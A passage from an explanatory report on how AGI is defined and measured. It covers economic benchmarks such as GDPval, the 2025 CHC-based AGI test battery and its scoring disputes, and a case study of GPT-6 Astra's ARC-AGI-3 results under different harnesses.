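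The opposite also happens in freelance markets, where people use AI work that doesn't meet a professional standard. Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, citing the Guardian, reports that Freelancer.com listings for correcting AI-generated work rose by 87 percent between August 2025 and June 2026. Graphic design was the most common category. One editor spent two to three hours on each card of an AI-made tarot deck, fixing extra fingers and doubled left feet. The Remote Labor Index would count AI work like this as a failure, even though the client used it as a first draft.

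*Digital Freelancers Find More Work and New Pressure on Pay* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a US survey from September 2026 in which 57.5 percent of people who needed digital or creative work did it themselves with AI, while 19.1 percent paid someone to do it. For a birthday invitation, a free design that is good enough is a better choice than an excellent one that costs $200. Wide use of AI for design is therefore not evidence that it outperforms designers.

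The value of AI to its users also does not show up reliably in anyone's profits. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to US consumers beyond what they paid for it. That is more than the $100 billion in profit specified in OpenAI's reported agreement with Microsoft, but none of it would have counted toward that figure because it is not profit.

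### What would show "most economically valuable work"

A perfect score on GDPval would not be enough to show that a system meets an economic definition of AGI. The 44 occupations it covers earn about $3 trillion a year, while all US wages come to more than $10 trillion, so a system could beat the experts at every task and still have been tested only on occupations that earn less than a third of US wages. The Remote Labor Index covers even less of the economy, as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge. It leaves out work that involves talking to clients, working in a team or physical labor, and they say that a system with a 100 percent automation rate might still do worse than people at such work.

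A convincing test would need to sample tasks from every occupation, including physical ones, in proportion to the working time they take up. It would compare the system with ordinary workers in each job, at a similar cost and with no more supervision than they get. Clients and colleagues would have to be able to answer questions and ask for changes. If the system then did better than people in occupations that account for more than half of jobs, of hours and of wages, there would be little room for dispute, because it would pass on every reasonable way of counting.

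Nothing published so far comes close to that. The first systems to pass some of the counts will probably fail others, as in the earlier example of the care workers.

People would also still disagree about reliability. Experts rated about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing entries on GDPval as catastrophic, for instance because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. That is just under 2 percent of all its work. An employee who did one task each working day and made such mistakes at that rate would make four or five a year. Someone might reasonably object that such a system does not outperform people even if it wins most comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues did not report how often the human experts made equally serious mistakes, so it is hard to say whether the objection is fair.

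The date of the sample is harder to settle. Mazeika and colleagues point out that when calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, those people moved to work that calculators could not do. Something similar may already be happening on Upwork. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours. If people keep moving to work that AI does badly, a system might outperform people at most of the work of 2024 but never at most of the work of the current year. Mazeika and colleagues expect that an AI able to do all of today's remote work would have skills general enough to learn the new jobs too. If they are right, a system would eventually meet the definition whichever date was used, but until then people would argue about whether it had met a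 definition that names neither date.

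## The 2025 test battery based on human intelligence tests

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors proposed measuring the mental abilities behind paid work, rather than sampling the work itself as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index do. *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and it adapts tests that psychologists use on people to check whether a system meets this definition. The co-authors include Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the tests, and Gary Marcus. Marcus had earlier wanted an AGI to be able to cook in any kitchen, but the 2025 definition requires no physical work.

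A system's results add up to an AGI Score between 0 and 100 percent. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. This definition is far more specific than Google DeepMind's levels, OpenAI's stages or the economic definitions, because it names the tasks and often the result a system needs on each.

### Where the ten abilities come from

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is a hierarchical model of human mental abilities that psychologists derived using factor analysis, a method for finding test scores that rise and fall together. Suppose 1,000 people take a vocabulary test, a general-knowledge quiz and two kinds of logic puzzle. If people who do well on vocabulary usually do well on the quiz, and people who do well on one kind of puzzle usually do well on the other, an analyst infers two broad abilities, acquired knowledge and reasoning. If vocabulary scores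 also rise with puzzle scores, though less closely, the analyst adds a general ability above both.

Raymond Cattell drew roughly this line between reasoning and knowledge, John Horn added more abilities, and John Carroll surveyed decades of such studies in a 1993 book. McGrew combined their models into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises it, the model has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, 16 broad abilities in the middle, and more than 80 narrow ones, such as memory span, at the bottom. Fourati (2025) reports in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that nearly all major IQ tests adopted the CHC approach over the past three decades. Psychologists still argue about the theory, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite two papers that challenge it.

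The battery leaves out smell, touch and bodily movement and groups most of what remains into ten abilities. The grouping affects the total score. McGrew's list of 16 treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, but the battery follows a later version of the theory that separates them. The separation is reasonable, since learning a stranger's name is different from recalling an old friend's. But if they were combined, and the resulting nine abilities had equal weight, GPT-5 would score 61 instead of 57.

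### How a system earns points

Hendrycks and colleagues give each ability 10 points and divide them among narrower abilities, 47 in total across the battery. They chose equal weights partly to reward breadth and partly because they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, reasoning scores strongly predict other test scores, which might justify giving reasoning a larger weight, but the same need not be true of AI.

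In science, for example, a system can earn one point each for physics, chemistry and biology, up to a maximum of two. The chemistry point requires a 5, the top grade, on the Advanced Placement (AP) exam, a college-level exam that American students take in high school. The physics point requires a 5 on two AP exams. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a 5 often puts someone at about the 80th percentile or higher of test takers. Social science and history are scored similarly, so full marks for general knowledge require 5s in at least six subjects.

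Induction, or finding the rule behind a pattern, is scored by percentile instead. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, which asks the test-taker to pick the missing piece of a grid of shapes. Hendrycks and colleagues keep two sets private so that no model can train on them, and present each set in both pictures and words. In each format, a system earns no points below the 50th percentile of people, one point from the 50th up to the 90th, and two points at the 90th or above. A system at the 70th percentile in both formats would earn two of the four points.

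To test long-term storage, graders give the system new information, expose it to 48 hours' worth of other experiences (a week's worth for some items) and then question it in a new session. It may have to match names to faces, use a cipher it learned or explain a story character's motives. In one item, it must recall at least 90 percent of a list of 10 to 20 words without adding many wrong ones.

The battery awards some points all or nothing. A system earns the two points for visual reasoning only if it does well on every kind of task, including scoring above 80 percent on each of five named tests. One of these tests is reading clock faces, so a system that scored 95 percent on the other four and 79 percent on clocks would get neither point.

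### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

| Ability (10 points each) | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, popular culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0 | 7 |
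| Working memory | Holding and changing words, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering new faces, stories and lists | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising and generating images, mazes | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, speaking naturally, rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, arithmetic, reaction time | 3 | 3 |
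| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored nothing because the version tested could not process images or sound. Another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. Neither model earned any of the 10 points for long-term storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI. They liken this to amnesia, because a model that cannot keep what it learns must be told the background again in every conversation.

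The project's website and the later text of the paper give GPT-5's total as 57, the sum of the ten scores. Fourati gives 58, as does the AI Safety Newsletter's *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms*, which the Center for AI Safety published when the paper was new. The higher figure was probably the first published total, since corrected.

As of August 2026, the website still scored only these two models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) takes its frontier-model scores from the 2025 table. Anyone may score a newer system, but the published totals are a poor guide to what the best models could do by late 2026.

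### An average can hide a zero

As percentages, GPT-5's ten scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their average is 57, but their minimum is 0. Their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is also 0 because one score is 0.

Hendrycks and colleagues average the ten scores but warn that the average could mislead. They describe a system that scores 90 percent overall but zero on long-term storage, and say its amnesia would severely limit it. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which supports using the lowest score more than using the average. Their remedy is to publish all ten scores alongside the average.

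The table compares this amnesiac system with three others, including a hypothetical GPT-5 whose only improvement is a 30 percent score for storage.

| System | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent on every ability | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 percent on nine abilities, 0 on storage | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 with 30 percent on storage | 60 | 54 | 30 |

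The choice of rule therefore decides whether adding a modest memory to GPT-5 would count as a small step or as most of the progress it has ever made. The choice does not matter if the pass mark is 100 percent, because a system can average 100 only by scoring 100 on every ability. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to have 100 percent in mind, since they give the obstacles to AGI as the reason a system was unlikely to reach that score within a year. But they do not explicitly say which total makes a system AGI, and anyone who accepts a lower one has to choose a rule.

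Weights raise the same problem. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that equal weights treat a system with excellent knowledge but no speed as equivalent to one with excellent speed but no lasting memory, though the second is much further from general intelligence. If storage counted twice as much as each of the other abilities, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to 52. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

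### The coherence-based rescoring

Fourati, a researcher at the Saudi university KAUST, objects to averaging because it lets a strong ability make up for a missing one. General intelligence, in Fourati's view, requires "coherent sufficiency", meaning adequate ability everywhere. To measure it, Fourati replaces the average with a family of averages that depend on a number *p*. For *n* scores, from *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the formula is:

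((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. Scores of 90 and 10 give 50 when *p* is 1, 30 when *p* is 0 (where the formula becomes the geometric mean) and 18 when *p* is −1. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 to get the final score.

| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Final score |
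|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Fourati started from the total of 58. The same calculation with the current scores gives about 23, so the correction hardly matters.

Two arbitrary choices matter more. The first is how to treat zeros. GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, but Fourati reports 16 because the calculation replaces every zero with a tiny positive number, about a millionth of full marks, so that a single zero doesn't make the mean 0. A floor of 1 percent would be just as easy to defend, since no test can tell an ability of 1 percent from none, and it would raise the geometric mean to 39 and the final score to about 36. The second choice is the range of *p*. Averaging only from 0 to 1, with Fourati's own floor, gives a final score of about 45. GPT-5's abilities are uneven on any of these figures, but the claim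 that it is 24 percent of the way to AGI is no firmer than the claim that it is 57 percent of the way.

Fourati argues that 24 is the better number because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18 and 10 percent. GPT-4's score of 7 is likewise close to its 6 percent on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the designers made them, and an easier benchmark would have matched 57 or 95 just as well.

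Fourati also applies the strict averages within each ability. GPT-5's 60 percent for hearing drops to nearly 0 because it scored zero on rhythm, musical judgment and telling similar speech sounds apart. The more parts a battery divides an ability into, the more likely a zero becomes, so scores under this rule partly depend on how the battery's designers divided the abilities.

Many people would also fail a rule based on the weakest score. A blind professor would score zero for visual processing, so a geometric mean would put her general intelligence at zero. Memory loss is harder to judge. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, but he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. A low score under Fourati's rule would reflect Molaison's dependence on others but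 misrepresent the professor's intelligence. This suggests that a missing ability should count heavily only when other abilities or ordinary aids can't replace it.

### Would a well-educated adult score 100?

A score of 100 percent requires much more than the stated definition does. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the battery, which is more than having a college degree. They do not report giving the battery to any group of people, so nobody knows what a well-educated adult would score.

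Under the scoring rules, the average score of well-educated adults would be well below 100. A system earns one point on each of ten speed tests if it at least matches the average well-educated adult, and one on each of six fluency tests, such as listing uses for a pencil in 60 seconds, if it matches the typical one. About half of well-educated adults fall below the average on any such test, so they would lose roughly 8 of these 16 points on average.

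A successful lawyer who is average in speed and fluency might score about 82. She has forgotten her school physics, chemistry and biology and never took calculus, so she loses two points for science and two for calculus. She loses one point each for competition-level algebra and geometry, and two on Raven's matrices, where she is at the 70th percentile. She loses another two because she can't reproduce a list of 20 unrelated words or a limerick two days after seeing them. An AI that matched her at everything would meet the definition in words but fall 18 points short of a full score.

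The obvious fix would be to give the battery to perhaps 1,000 well-educated adults and use their median total as the pass mark. This would be expensive, because the memory tests need a second session days later and the private puzzles would have to be kept secret. It would also lower the standard enough for a system to pass with a serious weakness, so the testers would still need a rule about low scores on single abilities.

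### Where graders can differ

*A Definition of AGI* covers all five parts of a decidable definition to some extent.

| Part | What the battery fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Ten abilities, 47 narrower ones and example questions | The exact questions, since the examples are not exhaustive |
| Comparison group | "A well-educated adult" | Who that is, and why some items use exam-takers or the general population instead |
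| Pass mark | The points for each item | The total that makes a system AGI |
| Test conditions | Time limits for some items, and whether some allow tools | Tools for many other items, and usually the number of attempts |
| Rule for interpreting the result | Points add up to a total | How to grade items that have no numerical standard |

Many items need a grader's judgment. A system earns two points if its voice sounds natural and not robotic, and one point if it can hold a conversation without long delays or too many interruptions. GPT-5 got two of these three points, but a stricter listener could reasonably have given it one.

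Hendrycks and colleagues say that they usually treat success on a named dataset as necessary but not sufficient for earning points, because a dataset rarely covers the whole of an ability. The appendix is less consistent. A score above 95 percent on a set of school arithmetic problems is "sufficient" for both arithmetic points, provided the model has not memorised the answers, whereas a system "must exceed" 85 percent on a common-sense test and could presumably still be refused the points. To detect memorisation, they advise graders to reword questions or use similar new ones, but they don't say how far the score may then drop.

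Small differences in measurement can move the total by several points. A system earns all four points for not inventing facts if it answers fewer than 5 percent of the questions on a particular factual quiz incorrectly, and none if it misses 5.1 percent. Another grader who ran the same quiz on a different day could easily get a different result for a model near the 5 percent threshold.

None of this affects GPT-5, because no plausible grader would have scored it near 100. Disagreements would begin with a system scoring in the nineties, for which a developer might announce 100 and a rival grader 94. Nobody has the authority to settle such a case. Aguilera Briones argues that anyone judging whether a definition can serve as a public standard should also ask who may certify results and revise the criteria.

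### Long context and search as substitutes

Developers have found ways around their models' weak memories. One is to lengthen the context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, so that the model can refer to a whole project without having learned any of it. Another is to have the model search for documents before it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make models seem more general than they are and lead people to misjudge when AGI will arrive.

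*A Definition of AGI* objects to relying on long context windows because the model has to process everything again. This takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and will not work for tasks that build up weeks of material. A rough calculation supports the point about weeks. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. A window of one million tokens would hold about six such days, which would be enough for most single tasks but far too little for a year in a job.

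Search makes up for a model's unreliable recall of facts from its training, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it also hides the lack of any growing record of the model's own experience. A search engine can find the date of a treaty, but it can't find what a colleague said about the treaty last Tuesday unless someone has written it down.

The strongest reply relies on a principle that Morris and colleagues defend: a definition should consider what a system can do, not how it does it. People keep diaries and look things up, and nobody thinks less of a doctor who checks a dose. If an assistant reliably recalls last month's meetings, its user has little reason to care whether the information is stored in the model's parameters or in a file. Burnell and colleagues would likewise test the whole system, including its built-in tools.

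Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that psychologists don't allow notes in a memory test either, because they want to measure memory itself. Each position makes sense for a different purpose. Results with search switched on are more useful to an employer, because staff will use the system that way. A researcher who wants to know why a system fails at long projects learns more by switching the aids off. The objection to workarounds also weakens as they improve. If a file of notes ever served a system as well over a year as memory serves a person, it would be hard to justify calling it a contortion.

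The battery's rules don't fully settle which aids count as part of the system. The storage tests take place in a new session with external tools disabled, and internet search is the only example given of such a tool. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a memory could be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. Suppose a product saves notes about each conversation and loads them automatically into the next. One grader could count the notes as part of the system and award up to 10 points, while another could count them as an external tool and award none. Both would be following the rules, yet a system with GPT-5's other scores could get 67 from the first grader and 57 from the second.

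### Do human abilities exist in machines?

Psychologists inferred the CHC abilities from differences among people. They count reasoning as one ability because people who are good at one kind of reasoning tend to be good at others. This pattern reflects human brains, schooling and upbringing, and it may not hold for a program trained on text. GPT-4's scores of 8 out of 10 for knowledge and 0 out of 10 for reasoning suggest that it doesn't. That combination would be very strange in a person, because human scores on the two tend to rise together.

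There is also some evidence that AI systems have something like a general factor. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which many different abilities rose together with the amount of computing used in training. But this factor would mostly reflect that larger models are better at nearly everything, which results from how companies build models and might not last if their methods changed.

A defender of the battery can accept all this and still say that it tests the right abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues set out to define AI that matches a person, so the list should cover what people can do, however a machine produces the results. On this view, CHC theory serves as a checklist so that testers don't forget hearing or memory, whether or not "visual processing" is a real component of GPT-5. This reply seems right as far as the choice of abilities goes.

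Human intelligence tests can be short because human abilities are correlated. A psychologist who gives someone Raven's matrices for 40 minutes learns something about how that person will cope with tax forms and chess. If these abilities aren't correlated in a machine, its score on the matrices is evidence only about matrices. Testers would need to sample each ability much more widely than they do with people, and a total of 100 would be weaker evidence about untested tasks than the same result from a human. Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this. They treat the matrices as a measure of abstract reasoning and not as a strong indicator of a system's overall intelligence, and they note that solving their example questions doesn't prove that a system has the ability.

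A few items transfer poorly from people to machines for a simpler reason. The point for naming things quickly depends partly on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink color of a word, such as "red" printed in blue. People are slower when the word and the ink conflict, and the battery requires this slowdown to be under 90 milliseconds. In a person, a small slowdown suggests fluent control. But a program that took ten seconds on every word, conflicting or not, would have no slowdown and would meet the requirement.

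Other critics think the list of abilities leaves something out. The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* imagines a hairdresser who gives a customer exactly the haircut he asked for and then tells him he looks awful. The post argues that language models behave similarly oddly because they lack something most people have, though it says nobody has yet defined it. The battery does include some social skills, such as working out what another person knows or feels, but a system could pass those tests and still behave like the hairdresser.

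This objection gives testers nothing to measure, and GPT-5 is a poor example of it, since a total of 57 implies that a good deal is missing. A system that scored 100 and still behaved like the hairdresser would be a much better example. People would then have the kind of evidence Daniell had about Wedgwood's scale, an everyday observation that the number could not be right. They could add a test for whatever had gone wrong.

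## One model judged by every definition: GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI had arrived. At the time, the battery's website still had scores only for older models. Over the following days, Nvidia's chief executive agreed with Brockman, but several researchers did not. The organization behind the most quoted test declined to call Astra AGI. Nearly all of them relied on the same published results.

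### The claims

Brockman made his claim at a press briefing. According to Axios, he closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that he added, "I think we're there." In an account from The New Stack, a technology news site, reproduced in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that no contract depended on the term any more and that it was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI, according to Business Standard.

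Sam Altman had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the podcast *Sources*, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He and Brockman don't quite contradict each other. Siegler thinks Brockman used a marketing term for marketing, which did OpenAI no harm once the Microsoft agreement no longer depended on the term.

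On Sunday, September 6, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that AGI had arrived with Astra. He credited 100,000 Nvidia chips, after deleting an earlier post that said 300,000 (Fortune, 2026). *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that he also promised 400,000 more. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he had already declared AGI in March, and TechSpot adds that he later dismissed the milestone as senseless on an earnings call. Brockman reposted Huang's message and said the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one".

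Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang does, since he sells the chips, but that is only a reason to discount his word. Marcus's better objection, quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, was that Huang "gave no evidence and no definitions". Marcus proposed ten criteria and said Astra met one or two.

Two Australian researchers gave Information Age different reasons for doubt. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, said that no definition was stable enough to judge Astra against. But the consultancy Forrester judged in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that Astra met criteria the firm had published in August 2025.

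### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Much of the argument was about the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. It consists of simple visual games on a 64-by-64 grid. A player gets no instructions and has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways. *Schema* (2026), a preprint about an AI agent that plays these games, lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that ARC Prize runs itself, and 55 more for competitions. Astra's headline scores come from the semi-private set.

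The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions it takes. When a player takes more actions than the human baseline for a level, ARC Prize divides the baseline by the player's number of actions and squares the result to get the credit for that level. Levels that the player does not complete earn nothing, and later levels count for more. An AI that finished every game but always took twice as many actions as the baseline would score only 25 percent. The penalty for extra actions keeps a system from scoring well by trying moves at random until something works.

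### Was the result 62.7 percent or 99.9 percent?

On launch day, ARC Prize reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. A model keeps the notes it chooses to write, but not its private reasoning before each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's launch, reports that the official harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses older material (compaction) when the record gets too long.

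ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort hardly affects Astra's score with the Provider Adapter. Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter at no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The top row is hard to explain by retained reasoning alone, because a model set to do no extra reasoning should have little to retain. Some of the difference probably comes from how the harnesses handle long records.

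ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a way to compare companies' models under equal conditions. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed that way. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, depends on stored reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a model plus other software scored the 99.9 percent, and that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 percent, completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Completing every level is easier than completing them efficiently, but the example suggests that harnesses can make up for many of a model's weaknesses.

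OpenAI had made the opposite argument in July about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut the text it generated to a sixth. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, and developers who use its models can turn them on too.

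The Provider Adapter result is better for comparing Astra with people, since ARC Prize's human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, although they were at a disadvantage in having no scratch pad for notes. The Standard harness is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7 percent, not the 99.9 percent that many reports use. The improvement is still very large.

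ARC Prize's belief that an AGI should manage on its own notes is harder to assess because it is a claim about what AGI is, which no measurement of Astra could confirm. Testing how well people play when they start each move with only their notes would help. If most did badly, the requirement would look too strict for a definition based on human ability.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, fight and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, because its human testers could not run code.

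### Do people score 100 percent or 48 percent?

ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. This is compatible with OpenAI's July estimate, based on ARC Prize's records of play, that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

*VISTA* (2026), a preprint that compares an AI system with first-time players, describes the human study. It involved 486 members of the public, not selected for any special skill. Ten people tried each game without having seen it before, with a suggested limit of 20 minutes and a cutoff of 30. ARC Prize included the game if at least two of the ten completed every level. "Humans can solve 100 percent" therefore means that at least two people out of ten finished each game, and a typical person might finish far fewer games.

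The baseline for a level comes only from the people who completed it. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organizers rank those people by number of actions and take the middle one, or the less efficient of the middle two if an even number of people finished. If only two of ten people complete the last level, the less efficient of the two sets the baseline. To score 100 percent, a player has to be as efficient as the middle finisher on every level, including levels that most testers never completed.

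Ordinary players lose points quickly under these rules. Suppose a game has five levels, weighted from 1 to 5. A player who matches the baseline on the first three and then runs out of time earns 6 of 15 points, or 40 percent. A player who completes all five but takes 1.5 times the baseline number of actions on each earns 44 percent. An average of 48 is about what one would expect.

The average tester is probably closer than the baseline to what people mean by "human-level", since the baseline is more like a person who is good at these games. But the figure of 48 is OpenAI's estimate, from a post in which it argued that the official harness understated its models' performance. ARC Prize paid testers $115 a session and $5 for each game they completed, so testers had more reason to finish games than to save actions. They might have scored higher if their pay had depended on efficiency.

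Astra beats OpenAI's 48 percent estimate for the average tester with either harness, though its score of 62.7 comes from the semi-private games and the estimate apparently comes from the public ones. It falls well short of 100 percent with the Standard harness and matches it with the Provider Adapter. With the Provider Adapter, it also needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average.

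### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Measured in actions, Astra learned these games at least as efficiently as the human baseline, but it cost much more. At maximum effort, the Standard run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games, while a human tester cost about $13 for each game attempted. ARC Prize counts actions rather than cost because actions measure how much experience a player needs before it understands a game.

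ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI because its definition of AGI covers "any skill". Its games have fixed rules, definite goals and a small format, and real situations often lack all three. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote after the Astra result that evidence for calling Astra AGI was still lacking. Walsh agrees that the test is narrow. He says it measures quick reasoning and adaptation but not the rest of human intelligence, and he doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI.

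Forrester accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts, which is unfair to ARC Prize because it set out the limits of its test before anyone had passed it. ARC Prize admits it was wrong to expect that the number of actions would still separate people from AI once AI could finish the games. A better criticism is that its post on Astra gives no condition under which it would agree that a system is AGI. It is already planning the next generation of tests, which may cover open-ended innovation. Unless someone states what would end the series, these tests can show that a system falls short of AGI but not that it has reached it.

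### The same evidence under five definitions

The table applies the report's main definitions to the public evidence about Astra.

| Definition | Verdict on Astra | What decides or blocks the verdict | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's levels | At least Emerging; anything higher is unproven | The share of tasks that counts as "most", and the comparison with skilled adults | Percentiles against skilled adults on an agreed list of tasks |
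| OpenAI's five stages | Innovators by OpenAI's short wording; Reasoners by Bloomberg's description, if a system must pass the stages in order | "Can aid in invention" has no pass mark; Bloomberg's Agents must work for several days | Records of work lasting days; any test of running an organization |
| OpenAI's Charter | Probably not AGI if physical work counts; otherwise unproven | "Most economically valuable work" | Comparisons with workers across many occupations, at a similar cost and with similar supervision |
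| The reported profit figure | Not AGI if OpenAI must already have earned about $100 billion; otherwise a matter of forecasting | The word "ability" | A profit forecast that both companies accept |
| The 2025 battery | No total | Each point depends on a particular test | Results for delayed memory, private puzzles, hearing and speed |

DeepMind's levels require human percentiles, but most of the scores in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, are percentages of tasks completed. Astra's 72.6 percent on OSWorld can't be compared with the human score of 72.4, because it comes from part of a newer version of the benchmark and includes credit for partly finished tasks. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, Astra scored 97.6 percent, which almost certainly puts it above the 99th percentile of skilled adults for that kind of problem. Astra may well be at least Competent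 on more than half of all cognitive tasks, but no published result establishes that. ARC Prize's records could give a percentile for one narrow skill if someone worked out what share of human testers Astra beat on each game, but it would be rough because each game had only ten testers.

The strongest evidence that Astra has reached the Innovators stage is in mathematics. Until recently, the best proven result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann reduced this to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped reduce it to 186. That clearly aids discovery, though "helped" doesn't specify how much the people involved contributed. Altman implied in 2024 that AGI would begin at about this stage, so by that standard Astra could be AGI. But AlphaFold also fits OpenAI's short description of an Innovator.

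The Charter verdict depends on evidence that OpenAI did not supply. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that one of the company's own tests of economic work was missing from the launch, and the launch tables contain no score for GDPval. Astra completed 41.4 percent of the office processes in AutomationBench, compared with 18.1 percent for its predecessor, but the table gives no human score. Outside results were mixed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that Artificial Analysis found Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on its version of GDPval. Whether Astra is "highly autonomous" is also arguable. OpenAI designed it to wait for the user before consequential decisions, but a good employee would do that too.

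Later evidence does not fill the gap. OpenAI published a test of everyday tasks, such as finding a nursery after moving house, on which Astra scored 80 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 49.3 percent. TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI yapay zekanın gündelik insan görevlerindeki başarı sonuçlarını açıkladı* does not report a human score. The tasks are also unpaid, so a count based on wages would leave them out.

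The profit figure applies to all of OpenAI's systems together, so no test of Astra alone could satisfy it.

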